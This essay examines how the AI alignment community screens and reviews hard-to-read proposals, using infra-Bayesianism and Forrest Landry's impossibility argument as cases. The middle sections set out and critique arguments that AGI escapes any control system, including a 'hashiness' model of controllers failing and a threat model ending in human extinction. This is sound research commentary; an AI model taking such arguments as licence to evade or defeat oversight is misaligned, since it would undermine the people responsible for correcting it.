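# How the AI alignment community evaluates dense, idiosyncratic proposals that few people can read

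## What these proposals are and why few people can judge them

AI alignment is research that aims to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, which is roughly how the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) defines it. Much of the work looks like ordinary machine learning. But some proposals consist of many pages of new mathematics, or are philosophy written in a vocabulary the author invented, and only a handful of people can follow them.

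One such theory is Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which concerns how an agent should reason about a physical world that contains the agent itself. They posted it on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, at the end of November 2021. It received votes, but nobody commented for more than five weeks. Kosoy mentioned this on a weekly call, and another participant then wrote *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*, which offers some possible reasons: it was the holiday season, only some of the forum's readers could follow the proofs, and the post had left the front page with nothing elsewhere linking to it. One reader, who also had a new baby and a paper to revise, replied that they had wanted to look into it but the "dense, novel math notation" made them put it off until they forgot. These explanations don't include anyone reading the theory and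 finding it bad.

A *formal proposal* is one whose main claims are definitions and theorems. A *philosophical proposal* is a prose argument about what concepts such as agency or values mean, and what follows for AI. Many proposals combine the two, with a theorem and an explanation of why it matters. Many also belong to *agent foundations*, the study of mathematical theories of goal-directed agents, including how they reason, decide and model themselves.

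A proposal can be hard to read for two reasons. A *dense* proposal takes a qualified reader days or more to understand because of its mathematics, length or terseness. An *idiosyncratic* proposal rests on concepts or notation that its author invented and few others use. A ninety-page paper in standard learning theory is dense, but any learning theorist can get through it in a week. A ten-page essay full of private terms takes an hour to read but may be the worse problem, because readers can wrongly believe they understood it, whereas readers of dense mathematics usually know when they don't understand.

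Infra-Bayesian physicalism is both dense and idiosyncratic. Kosoy and Appel work with "homogenous ultracontributions" and a "bridge transform", supply a glossary, and put the proofs in two further posts. Some of the strangeness is only in the names. The *infra-Bayesianism* entry on nLab, a mathematics wiki, describes the basic object of the wider theory, the infradistribution, as a generalisation of credal sets. These are sets of probability distributions that specialists in imprecise probability already use, so the description gives them a familiar starting point. But to understand the bridge transform, a newcomer has to start from Kosoy and Appel's own definition.

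### Why qualified readers are scarce

The field is small, and very few people in it work on this kind of theory. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents. (AI safety is the broader effort to prevent harm from AI, with alignment as a core part.) Its table lists only three active organisations under agent foundations: Dovetail Research with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Together, these eight people make up a little over one percent of the total. The table also lists a team of ten at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for years the best-known group of this kind, but marks the team as closed in 2024.

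These numbers are rough guesses the analyst made from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output. One commenter estimated from past revisions that the whole dataset might be 50 to 100 percent too low. It also counts organisations, so it would miss people who work alone. Still, tripling the figure gives only 24 people, and some of them wrote the proposals that need judging.

Counting by research agenda gives much the same picture. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that three full-time people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism, and between one and ten on each of several other theoretical agendas. For the routine work of adjusting models by correcting their outputs, the estimate is over 500 "in some sense". In its lists of published critiques, the review names Matolcsi as the only critic of the learning-theoretic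 agenda and also as the only critic of a quite different agenda, on heuristic explanations of neural networks. The reviewers may well have missed other critics, since they spent about two hours on each entry and concede that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". Proposals that nobody can read are likely to be missing from the lists for the same reason.

Some of these proposals also require expertise in several fields at once. To judge infra-Bayesian physicalism, a reader needs convex analysis, reinforcement learning theory, some algorithmic information theory, and a philosophical view on when a physical process counts as carrying out a computation. Plenty of mathematicians could check the proofs, but most wouldn't know why alignment researchers care about the result, and many of the researchers who do care couldn't check the proofs. Existing venues don't bring these kinds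 of expertise together well. The team planning the Alignment journal, a forthcoming peer-reviewed venue, points out that traditional journals publish relevant work in mathematics, philosophy or neuroscience but often don't know the alignment literature, while machine-learning conferences often don't support work that goes beyond conventional computer science.

Even qualified readers may disagree about what counts as a good result. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three things that researchers mean by "alignment": that an AI reliably does the task its users set, that it does not worsen bad trends in society, and that it does not pursue goals of its own in ways that could end in a takeover. These aims can conflict. For example, someone worried about misinformation will welcome a method that makes a model hallucinate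 less, but someone worried about takeover may object that it makes the model more competent without making its goals any safer. Jha and colleagues suggest separate pools of reviewers for the different aims, which would at least keep reviewers from judging work by an aim it wasn't meant to serve. For agent foundations, though, the pool might consist of just the eight people mentioned above.

Outside checking is also uncommon in the field. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red-team study (a deliberate attempt by outsiders to break the result) of its central claim. This is limited evidence, since one person coded only ten papers and the 95 percent confidence interval for the share with such a citation extends to about 28 percent. The papers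 all came from empirical areas such as training on human feedback and interpretability, so the result doesn't transfer directly to theorems, where independent verification mostly means that somebody else reads the proof. It does suggest that strange theories aren't being singled out for neglect.

### How the forums work

Much of the public discussion of these proposals takes place on two linked websites. LessWrong is a community site about reasoning that started in 2009. Almost anyone can write there, though moderators review new users and may reject their posts. The Alignment Forum is narrower, and it launched on 29 October 2018 to replace the earlier Agent Foundations Forum, according to an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The LessWrong team runs both sites on one database, and every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong.

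In August 2021 the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* put the membership at 50 to 100 people, who can post and comment without review and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. The forum still publishes that figure in *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Nonmembers can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promotes the post, or they can submit it to the Alignment Forum, where the administrators promise a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation if they reject it. LessWrong publishes submitted posts in the meantime. Becoming a member is harder. Working on alignment professionally is not enough, and an offer is likely only after several existing members are excited about someone's work.

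LessWrong's front page ranks posts by a mix of recency and *karma*, the score each post gets from votes. Votes from users with more karma count for more, and votes from Alignment Forum members also feed a separate score on that forum. LessWrong asks users to treat an upvote as meaning "I want to see more of this". That rule is sensible for a front page, but it makes karma a poor guide to whether a theorem is true, because a reader can want more of something after reading only the introduction. In 2022 the site began experimenting with a separate vote for agreement, but only on comments.

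The reasons for and against a proposal therefore have to come from the comments, but a post slides down the page within days or weeks, and a careful reader may need that long just to finish a dense one. One user complained under the LessWrong FAQ that commenting late is hardly worth it because few people will see the comment. The Alignment journal team judges that online forums often lack deep expert review for anything but the most popular work. By mid-2021 the Alignment Forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or four to five comments per post, so five weeks without a comment was unusual, but it did happen to other posts. *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* lists research found in a search of about 200 posts for work that was at least two weeks old and had 20 or more points but no comments or links back on the forum.

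Lack of interest doesn't explain this very well. When the forum's founders asked 34 early users what they wanted to see, new theoretical research rated highest at 4.4 out of 5, slightly ahead of machine-learning research at 4.2. However, working through theoretical research takes much more effort than wanting to see it.

### The four questions

Anyone who evaluates one of these proposals has to answer four questions:

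1. What is the author claiming?
2. Is it correct?
3. Does the formal part match the informal claim?
4. Would it help if it were true?

A proposal can pass one of these questions and fail the next. Suppose an author announces a design for "tame" AI agents and claims that a tame agent can never do large-scale harm. The agent earns a task reward of between 0 and 10 points and loses 2 points for every variable in its world that ends up different from how it started. The theorem is that an agent maximising this score will never change more than five variables. The two-line proof is that changing six or more loses the agent at least 12 points, so its total is negative, when it could have scored 0 by doing nothing.

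Many readers will misread the first question because they will take "tame" to mean "obedient". The author only means that the agent changes few variables. A reader could clear this up by asking.

The proof assumes that doing nothing scores 0, but variables can change without the agent acting. If four variables would change by themselves, an idle agent scores −8. If the only alternative earns the full 10 points and leaves eight variables different, it scores 10 − 16 = −6. That is better than −8, so the agent takes it and exceeds the limit of five. The theorem is therefore false as stated, but it would be correct with the added assumption that nothing changes unless the agent acts.

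The result still doesn't match the claim about harm, because one of the five variables might be whether a reactor's coolant valve is open. The author can fix this too, by counting units of harm instead of variables. The same two lines then prove the author's original claim, that the agent never does more than five units of harm.

The proposal does badly on the fourth question. Using the theorem would require a measure of harm that covers everything a powerful AI might affect, and a training method that reliably produces an agent that maximises exactly this score. Anyone who had both would already have solved most of the alignment problem, so the result is close to useless even though the mathematics is correct.

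A *proof assistant* is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof in a formal language. It would have caught the mistake about drifting worlds, but not the valve or the missing measure of harm, because those are failures on the third and fourth questions.

### Outcomes and errors

Three things can happen to a proposal. It is *vetted* if qualified readers work through the four questions and publish a verdict with reasons, favourable or not. It is *ignored* if nobody qualified reads it in full, or if those who do never state their conclusions publicly. It is *misread* if people judge a claim the author didn't make. For example, a reader who took "tame" to mean "obedient" might describe a tame agent that disobeys orders, post this as a refutation, and convince everyone who hadn't read the definition.

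The community can make two kinds of error about a proposal. A *false rejection* is dismissing or ignoring a proposal that was worth pursuing. A *false acceptance* is endorsing or funding a proposal that is wrong or useless. Misreading a proposal can lead to either error. Vetting should make both less likely, but competent readers also make mistakes.

Any tally of known mistakes will probably undercount false rejections, because a false acceptance leaves behind grants, citations and follow-up papers, while a false rejection may leave only an old post with a few votes. The Alignment Forum leans towards rejection on purpose. According to a reply under its FAQ, researchers should be able to trust that everything there will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives".

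Navaie argues that researchers should scrutinise every safety claim in alignment as though it were false, because some failures would be irreversible. That seems right for a claim that someone is about to rely on, say in deciding whether to release a model. It is much less clear that researchers should apply the same standard when choosing what to read. A qualified person might spend days or weeks on a proposal that wasn't worth reading, but if a good one is passed over, nobody may look at the idea again.

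## Deciding whether a proposal deserves a full reading

A qualified reader needs days to work through all four questions, and nobody can do that for every proposal. Evaluation therefore starts with *screening*, a short first look to decide whether a proposal gets a full reading. Screeners turn most proposals away, usually without having found a mistake in them.

### What screening saves and what it loses

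The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose authors post 1,000 proposals, of which five are worth pursuing, and each takes 20 hours to read in full. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each proposal passes 80 percent of the worthwhile ones and 5 percent of the rest. Four of the five get through, along with about 50 of the other 995.

Reading every proposal in full would take 20,000 hours. If the eight people in active agent foundations organisations shared the work, each would spend 2,500 hours on it, which is more than a working year. Screening every proposal takes 167 hours and reading the 54 that pass takes 1,080, for a total of about 1,250 hours, or 6 percent of the time. Screening misses one worthwhile proposal, but reading everything to catch it would take another 18,750 hours.

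Still, 50 of the 54 proposals read in full turn out not to be good. Someone who reads ten of the 54 has a more than 40 percent chance of finding no good ones, and could easily conclude that reading strange proposals is a waste of time, even though the screen is working as designed.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of proposals that are worthwhile to begin with. The same screen gives these averages:

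| Proposals | Worthwhile | Pass the screen | Worthwhile share of those | Total hours | Hours per worthwhile proposal found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 88 | 45% | 1,930 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 54 | 7% | 1,250 | 310 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 51 | 1.6% | 1,190 | 1,480 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 504 | 0.8% | 11,750 | 2,940 |

With 50 worthwhile proposals in 1,000, the screen rejects ten of them, so a looser screen would probably be better. The last row has the same five good proposals as the second row but 9,000 more bad ones, and finding a good one takes over nine times as much effort.

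A second screener helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 20 percent of worthwhile proposals, their errors are independent, and a proposal goes through when either passes it, together they miss only 4 percent. But if unfamiliar notation puts both of them off, they will reject the same proposals. Such shared errors are the main reason to worry about idiosyncratic proposals in particular.

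### What screeners look for

The quickest signal to check is the author's track record. People who have produced good theorems are more likely to produce others. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture got years of attention largely because of his earlier work. But relying on track record disadvantages newcomers and lets good researchers' bad ideas through. Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, was badly wrong about vitamin C.

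Screeners also want a short statement of the main claim. An author who can't state it in a paragraph may not have a definite claim. But readers who see only the conclusion may reject a surprising result because it sounds absurd without its argument, and accept a dull one because its familiar terms make it sound sensible.

A sub-claim that a reader can test within an hour, such as a lemma, a worked example or a small simulation, is better evidence. The mistake in the "tame" agent theorem, for instance, took one line of arithmetic to find. But the part that's easy to check may be unimportant. An author can surround one bad step with correct textbook lemmas, and a false aside may not damage the main argument.

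The slowest signal is how the author responds to counterexamples. It would be a good sign if the author responded to the drifting world by adding the missing assumption to the "tame" theorem. Telling readers they have misunderstood, without showing where, is a bad sign, though authors who really have been misunderstood often do this too. The signal is also unavailable when nobody has questioned the author.

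The last two signals allow a quick check between the first screen and a full reading. Suppose a reader spends an hour testing one sub-claim from each of the 54 surviving proposals, and this rules out half of the 50 bad ones and none of the good ones. Those 54 hours would save 500 hours of full reading.

### Checklists for spotting cranks

Other fields faced this problem long before alignment did. In the 1990s the mathematical physicist John Baez wrote a half-joking "crackpot index" for scoring revolutionary theories of physics. A theory starts at −5 points. It gains 1 point for every statement widely agreed to be false, 10 for every invented term that isn't properly defined, 40 for claiming that the scientific establishment is conspiring against the author, and 50 for claiming to be revolutionary without giving any concrete testable predictions.

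In 2008, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. He wanted to decide in about ten minutes whether a supposed solution to a famous problem was worth reading. Some of the signs are superficial, such as not using TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics, or dwelling on deep philosophical implications. Others concern the content, such as misunderstanding the question, never mentioning a known impossibility result that the paper conflicts with, or using a method that seems to prove something much stronger that may be false.

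Neither list fits alignment well. A theorem about idealised agents may make no testable predictions, which would add 50 points to its score on Baez's index, and almost every alignment proposal has philosophical implications. Baez's rule about new terms works better because it penalises only undefined ones. Kosoy and Appel's term "ultracontributions" is strange, but it comes with a definition and a glossary. Aaronson's signs about content are more useful than his superficial ones because they point to possible flaws in the argument. The sign about proving too much mattered in the field's best-documented screening dispute.

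### Forrest Landry's impossibility argument

Forrest Landry, a philosopher from outside the alignment field, argues that no method can keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe in the long run. Remmelt Ellen, who was running research programmes in AI safety, read a draft and disliked its ambiguous prose and its confidence, but could not dismiss it. About five months later, Ellen questioned Landry on a three-hour call. Some answers made sense, while others sounded to Ellen like "word salad". After months of cross-checking, Ellen came to accept the argument and tried more than ten times to summarise it for alignment researchers.

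Ellen's *The Control Problem* (2023) is one of these attempts. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. AGI here means machinery that learns, and that maintains and replaces all its own parts without human help.
2. Keeping it safe requires a control system that detects the machinery's effects on the world, models and simulates them, compares them with some standard, and corrects them. Every one of these steps has limits, and no such system can track most of the physical side effects of its own parts.
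3. Parts wear out, and new variants replace them. Variants whose side effects happen to get them maintained and copied become more common, even if nobody planned this. Ellen calls the process "substrate-needs convergence".
4. Hardware needs conditions that people can't survive. Making chips, for example, involves temperatures above 1,400 °C. Over time, selection pushes the environment towards what hardware needs, control can't hold it back, and humans die out.

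The weak point is the step from incomplete control to insufficient control. A thermostat tracks almost nothing about the air in a room and still keeps the room warm. Ellen recognises this and asks whether the possible control exceeds the necessary control, but the essay doesn't estimate either quantity.

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, publicly explained why he wouldn't go further than a light reading of an overview essay by Landry. The essay opens by claiming that it is "100% possible to know" that aligning AGI is 100 percent impossible, which Christiano thought would be an exaggerated claim even about perpetual motion machines. It compares its method to Galois theory and Gödel's theorem, both of which Christiano knows, but he found no mathematics in it and took the technical results it mentions as "at best an allegory". It relies on an "IM triple", a term he couldn't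 find defined in the essay or through Google. He also pointed out that having a child has complicated long-term effects too, and the essay didn't explain why its argument would rule out building AI but not having children. This is Aaronson's sign about proving too much. Christiano concluded that the whole scientific community would probably consider the writing crankery, and that the next step was a clearer explanation.

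In a long reply, Ellen said that Christiano had read one outline, which explained a method by analogy, and had criticized it for not containing the proof. Ellen argued that a reader in the 1930s could have dismissed a summary of Gödel's theorem for the same reason. Ellen also accused Christiano of a double standard, because he had once written that it "feels" as though it should be possible to avoid the worst misalignment, and nobody had demanded a proof of that. On the subject of children, Ellen replied that they need the same air, water and temperatures as other people, while self-maintaining hardware doesn't.

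The answer about children is good because it identifies a premise that applies to machines but not to people. The charge of a double standard is weaker, because Christiano was explaining why he found a research direction worth trying, while Landry was claiming certainty, which needs more support. The reply also contains a plain logical mistake, the claim that every valid step in a proof has a valid inverse, so that if Z follows from X, then X follows from Z. Every multiple of four is even, but not every even number is a multiple of four. The argument about AGI doesn't depend on this mistake, but a screener can reasonably count it against someone who promises a proof.

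Another researcher went somewhat further than Christiano, skimming a 134-page version of Landry's 517-page book on metaphysics without being able to make sense of it. The researcher then read about 50 pages of articles and found them fairly coherent but oddly worded and far too confident. The book uses words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in nonstandard senses. The researcher put the chance that Landry's work was crankery at over 90 percent, and asked why failures would build up until everyone died, when semiconductor factories notice and correct theirs. Ellen answered that factories can't become too harmful to people because they depend on a human economy, and that AGI as defined wouldn't have this constraint. The researcher didn't respond, which ended one of the more substantive exchanges in the dispute. Ellen and Landry now write "formal reasoning" instead of "proof".

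Tamsin Leake, who works on formal approaches to alignment, disputed the argument itself. Leake argued that a sufficiently intelligent and aligned AI would notice that its own growth was going to kill people and would choose a different policy, or shut itself down if nothing else worked. It could also design a robust successor, with enough error correction that its goals would practically never become corrupted. Ellen objected that this assumes the kind of control that the argument rules out. Error correction at one level, such as fixing flipped bits in memory, doesn't guarantee that anything will catch errors at a higher level, such as a hidden flaw in a neural network. Leake did assume that the AI could control its effects well enough, but Ellen had not shown that it couldn't. Another commenter on *The Control Problem* asked why the outcome was logically necessary, given that machines could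 use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answered that the argument concerns unplanned side effects of the hardware, whatever the machines decide to do, which clarifies the mechanism but doesn't show that the outcome is necessary.

The best argument against reading Landry is the time it would take. Ellen asked critics who were 95 percent sure that the reasoning was unsound to consider the other 5 percent. That's a fair request, since the average survivor in the invented example has only a 7 percent chance of being worthwhile and still gets a full reading. But Ellen also recommended spending months on the argument. If that means 300 hours, a reader could read 15 ordinary survivors in the same time and find one worthwhile proposal on average. Landry's result would have to be worth about 20 times as much as an ordinary worthwhile proposal to justify the time.

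Ellen could argue that Landry deserves a full reading because, if AGI can't be made safe, much of the field is working on an impossible problem and should be trying to stop AGI instead. That is the best case for reading Landry, and it has some force. But any author can raise the stakes by claiming more, so screeners who accepted this reasoning would spend their time on whoever made the boldest claims. Making the argument easier to check would help more.

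### What became of the formal model

Landry and Ellen tried to do this with Anders Sandberg, who worked for years as a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a call for collaborators, concedes that Landry's existing formal reasoning is not in a form other researchers can access. Landry reduced it to a simpler model over five conversations. Conveying that model to Sandberg took eight hours, and the organisers describe him as unusually quick at picking up new fields.

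In Sandberg's description, the model represents both the AGI and the controller meant to keep it aligned as functions on bit strings. The functions vary in complexity and in "hashiness", which is how thoroughly they mix information. If a function just copies the first bit of its input, the controller can predict the output by checking that bit. In a very hashy function, changing any bit of the input can scramble the whole output, so the controller may have no better method than running the function to see the result. If one output in a million is safe, it would take about a million runs on average to find an input that gives a safe one.

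That makes it plausible that some systems would take too many resources to control. It doesn't show that AGI must be one of them, because engineers might be able to build much less hashy systems. The researcher who put the chance of crankery above 90 percent expected Sandberg and Landry to write a sound paper, but expected its premises to be too strong for us to learn much about real AI from it.

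The organisers planned to draft at least one paper by April 2025. They also asked collaborators not to look for flaws until they understood the model, and to trust that this would be worth their time. They admitted that they couldn't give good evidence of that in advance. It's reasonable to want readers to understand a model before they attack it, but a screener has to decide whether to read the proposal in full before understanding it, and looking for flaws is one of the fastest ways to understand an argument.

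The team worked on the model from January to April 2025 in the AI Safety Camp programme, which published a summary describing the project as "a first, exploratory step". Its questions include whether the resources needed for control grow linearly, exponentially or with abrupt jumps, and whether there is any theoretical ground to build on. The summary doesn't mention a theorem. *Limits to Control Workshop* (2025), the announcement of a meeting that June with Landry and Sandberg, lists a forthcoming paper by Sandberg and two members of the team, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron. It also lists a talk by Sandberg on theoretical limits to control, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" No public version of the paper seems to have appeared, and it isn't among the posts on LessWrong's *Limits to Control* page, the latest of which is from August 2025.

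The attempt at formalisation has neither confirmed nor refuted Landry's argument. The question of how the demands of control grow is sensible, and much more modest than a claim of 100 percent certainty. The argument did get some attention from the community, and Ellen's 2023 essay had received 56 points and 46 comments by the time of that list. But no qualified reader seems to have worked through the whole argument and published an assessment. Christiano was right to stop where he did, given what he had read. However, one essay was weak support for his prediction about the entire scientific community, and other people could easily mistake that prediction for the result of a full review.

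### Who has to do the work

Ellen describes three ways to explain Landry's work, each with a problem. A simple version leaves out steps, and critics find the gaps. A complete version overwhelms people, and they give up. A formal version requires people to learn a new language first. Ellen thinks other people need to help with the translation, and doubts that one person is enough.

Many in the community think authors should make their proposals clear, rather than leaving readers to decipher them. Alignment has no standard textbook, so authors can't assume that others share their basic concepts, and omitting a step that seems obvious will lose some readers. Expecting clarity also guards against pseudoscience, which often consists of a long, inscrutable text with a dramatic conclusion, whose author tells every critic that they have misunderstood. If readers had to refute such texts before rejecting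 them, anyone could use up the field's time by writing more.

On the other hand, writing for strangers takes a lot of time, and an author may get more done by writing only for people who already accept the same premises. Suppose a clear rewrite takes 40 hours and saves each reader five. Eight people have to read it before it saves as much time as it took, and an agenda with three researchers will never have that many readers. Adding explanation also makes a text longer, which puts off the readers it was supposed to help. But this defence only covers work meant for a small circle. An author who thinks that AGI will kill everyone, and wants the whole field to change direction, has to persuade people outside that circle.

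The argument also extends to votes. In *Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting*, the LessWrong user soycarts (2025) complained that a post can take hours to write and then be downvoted after a "10-second vibe check". soycarts proposed requiring downvoters to give a reason, either by choosing a label or by writing at least 30 characters. One commenter replied that nobody owes a post their attention and that readers care about its value, regardless of the effort that went into it. Another sympathised but admitted only skimming the post because it was taking too long to parse, and advised putting as much of the content as possible at the start so that readers can quickly tell whether it's relevant to them. A LessWrong administrator allowed soycarts to ask for reasons but not to require them.

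Asking for reasons seems right, because an author could learn what to fix even from "I couldn't find the main claim." Authors often don't get that much. One newcomer submitted a proposed measure of alignment to LessWrong and was told that it was too simple, then, after adding detail, that it was too complex. A moderator eventually explained that they had a policy of not reading it closely enough to judge it, and didn't expect to approve any version as a first post.

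The two sides are partly arguing about different stages. It's reasonable to expect anyone who wants a reading to write a page that states the claim, defines the new terms and gives one example someone can check. This might take an afternoon and would help every screener. A complete exposition for outsiders might take months, so it makes more sense to divide the work once somebody has found a reason to think the proposal is worth it.

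### Theories written with language models

The number of strange theories has risen sharply since 2025, because a language model can produce one in an evening. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, reported that year that the site was getting 10 to 20 new users a day who described discovering an emergent or recursive process while talking to a chatbot. At one post each, that is 3,650 to 7,300 posts a year, and skimming each for ten minutes would take roughly 600 to 1,200 hours. Many of these posts are not alignment proposals, but the same moderators have to sort through them.

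In March 2025, LessWrong published a policy on writing done with language models. Authors may use a model for help, but they must add substantial value of their own and include nothing they haven't verified or don't understand. As a rough guide, they should spend at least one minute per 50 words. That is 100 minutes for a 5,000-word theory, far less than a careful reader would need. Moderators are stricter with first posts and reject those that rely heavily on a model. Their standard rejection notice mentions posts that introduce a new concept and terminology to explain how language models work, often involving recursion, emergence or consciousness. The site displays rejected posts with the reasons, so outsiders can check the decisions for mistakes.

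A rule like this will sometimes block a good idea from someone who writes poor English and used a model to fix it, but it's hard to see what else the moderators could do. The flood of submissions pushes the site towards the last row of the table, where there are as many good proposals as before but each takes far more work to find. The moderators might use AI tools to do some of the reading, but those tools make mistakes too.

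Language models have made some of the old signals nearly worthless, because anyone can now produce fluent prose, correct TeX, a plausible bibliography and a crisp summary of the main claim without having a real idea. Track record is harder to fake, so screeners will be tempted to rely on it more, which hurts unknown authors with good ideas. Signals that take some work from both the author and the reader are fairer. An unknown author can still offer a lemma that a reader can check in an hour, and explain on a call what happens to the theorem when one of its assumptions fails.

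## Finding readers and explainers for a difficult proposal

A proposal that passes screening still needs someone to work through it, and a dense, idiosyncratic one may need an explainer before it can get many readers. Infra-Bayesianism, the wider theory behind Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism, has had at least eleven introductions since 2021. Even so, almost six years passed between the first posts and an implementation by a team that included neither Kosoy nor Appel.

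### What the theory is for

An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. Proofs that such an agent will learn to act well usually assume *realizability*, meaning that one hypothesis on the list is exactly true. This assumption can't hold in the real world, which contains the agent itself and other agents at least as complex. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some known class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself fall outside it, and if Bob uses one that does, Alice's assumption about him is false.

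Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Appel and Kosoy's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) gives the example of a hypothesis that every other bit in a stream is 0. This hypothesis doesn't specify the remaining bits, so it corresponds to a set of probability distributions. The agent scores each action by its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set and picks the action with the highest score.

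*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be worked by hand. A slot machine has two arms, and each pull pays 1 or 0. The first arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the agent doesn't know what determines the exact values. An agent that judges each arm by its worst case compares 0.3 with 0.4 and pulls the second arm. An agent that treats all the values as equally likely compares 0.5 with 0.6 and does the same. If we add a third arm that always pays with probability 0.45, the worst-case agent switches to it, because 0.45 is higher than 0.4, while the averaging agent stays with the second arm.

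Learning from evidence is harder, and it's where the unfamiliar mathematics comes in. In another of Appel and Kosoy's examples, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It may be in either of two worlds and has no probabilities for them. World A pays 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. World B pays 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says, but if the coin lands heads it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in A and costs nothing in B. That leaves what to say on heads:

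| Plan for heads | Expected reward in A | Expected reward in B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should plan to say "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what it can still win, either answer wins 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent has no reason to keep to its plan. To stay consistent, it must remember what the tails branch contributed to the plan, which was 0.5 in A and 0.25 in B. A set of probability distributions doesn't include those numbers, so Appel and Kosoy attach them to the distributions, creating the first of the theory's new objects.

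### From the first posts to the silence

Appel and Kosoy posted the introduction to their infra-Bayesianism sequence on 26 August 2020, after five months of work. They warned that nobody could read the sequence in a single sitting and organised a group readthrough on Discord. Discussion on LessWrong fell away quickly. The site's index lists 62 comments on the introduction, 20 and 7 on the two main technical posts that followed, and one on an instalment from that December, which the site estimates takes an hour to read.

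Some people admired the theory anyway. One reviewer called the sequence their favourite agent foundations work of 2020, "without actually understanding it", and hoped that braver readers would explain it to everyone else. The reviewer was honest about this, but such praise is weak evidence about the theory, and anyone who saw it without the caveat could mistake it for an informed judgment.

The first digests came in early 2021. Adam Shimi wrote a long summary in January, and in March Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy for AXRP, a podcast about research on risks from AI. Filan hoped the interview would give people context for the sequence without replacing it. An interviewer can stop an author at the first confusing sentence, which readers of a post can't do. One person later said this episode was the first thing on the subject they hadn't given up on.

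Infra-Bayesian physicalism appeared in November 2021 and met with five weeks of silence, which Kosoy, who has since joined the Alignment journal's board, mentioned on a call. *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* followed with a search for other neglected posts. Its criteria were loose. A post could qualify even if it had comments on LessWrong, and some of the posts may have been clear enough not to need any. *Promising posts* argued that even a 10 percent chance that an author was stuck for lack of feedback justified bringing such posts back from time to time.

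People in the thread suggested other remedies:

- Jon Garcia proposed a flag for posts that need feedback. A flagged post would keep returning to the front page, less often as comments came in.
- Someone else wanted to limit authors to two or three flags at a time, or to let them pay for comments out of their own karma.
- Others thought readers should leave a quick, possibly bad comment rather than none.

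The flag would help most with posts that people had missed or forgotten, and less with posts they found difficult. The reader who put off infra-Bayesian physicalism because of its notation had already seen the post, and a reminder would not have made the notation easier. They said a summary of what someone else got out of the post would have helped.

Kosoy and Appel's post now has 24 comments, many of them requests for help. Three readers had such different needs that one explanation could hardly have suited them all. One described "a giant wall of math that you have no intuition for". Another wanted to know why the theory matters, "basically without math", and worried that the authors kept overshooting in complexity. The third already saw why it mattered and wanted a gentle introduction to the mathematics.

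A reader asked Kosoy to explain the theory's "monotonicity principle" without symbols. Kosoy answered that, roughly, the more computations the universe runs, the better, which implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome. The reader asked how that could describe humans, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know", and Kosoy later called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. The reader reached this objection in two questions, despite having complained of forgetting what the symbols meant.

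### The explainers

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, found infra-Bayesianism very promising but thought it had a communication problem. *[Closed] Job Offering* (2022), which Demski posted that March, advertised for someone to explain it. Several people had told Demski that they had tried the existing write-ups and given up. Demski had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back over the notes more than once, but still couldn't apply the ideas with confidence.

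Applicants for the job had to understand the mathematics fully and be good editors. Few people can do both, and those who can might prefer to do their own research. Morgan Rogers (2022) passed the advertisement on to a chat group of category theorists the next day, in *Infrabayesianism*, marked "Not category theory". Somebody later asked whether the job had led to a hire and any output, and was told "Yes".

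More introductions followed that year. Filan (2022) published a second interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, and Thomas Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022) covered realizability and decision theory. Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022), in *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, gave readers problems to solve. Appel, who posts as Diffractor, had argued that people learn and remember more this way than by "slogging through the old posts". But Appel couldn't tell how hard the exercises were until people had worked through all of them, and few had.

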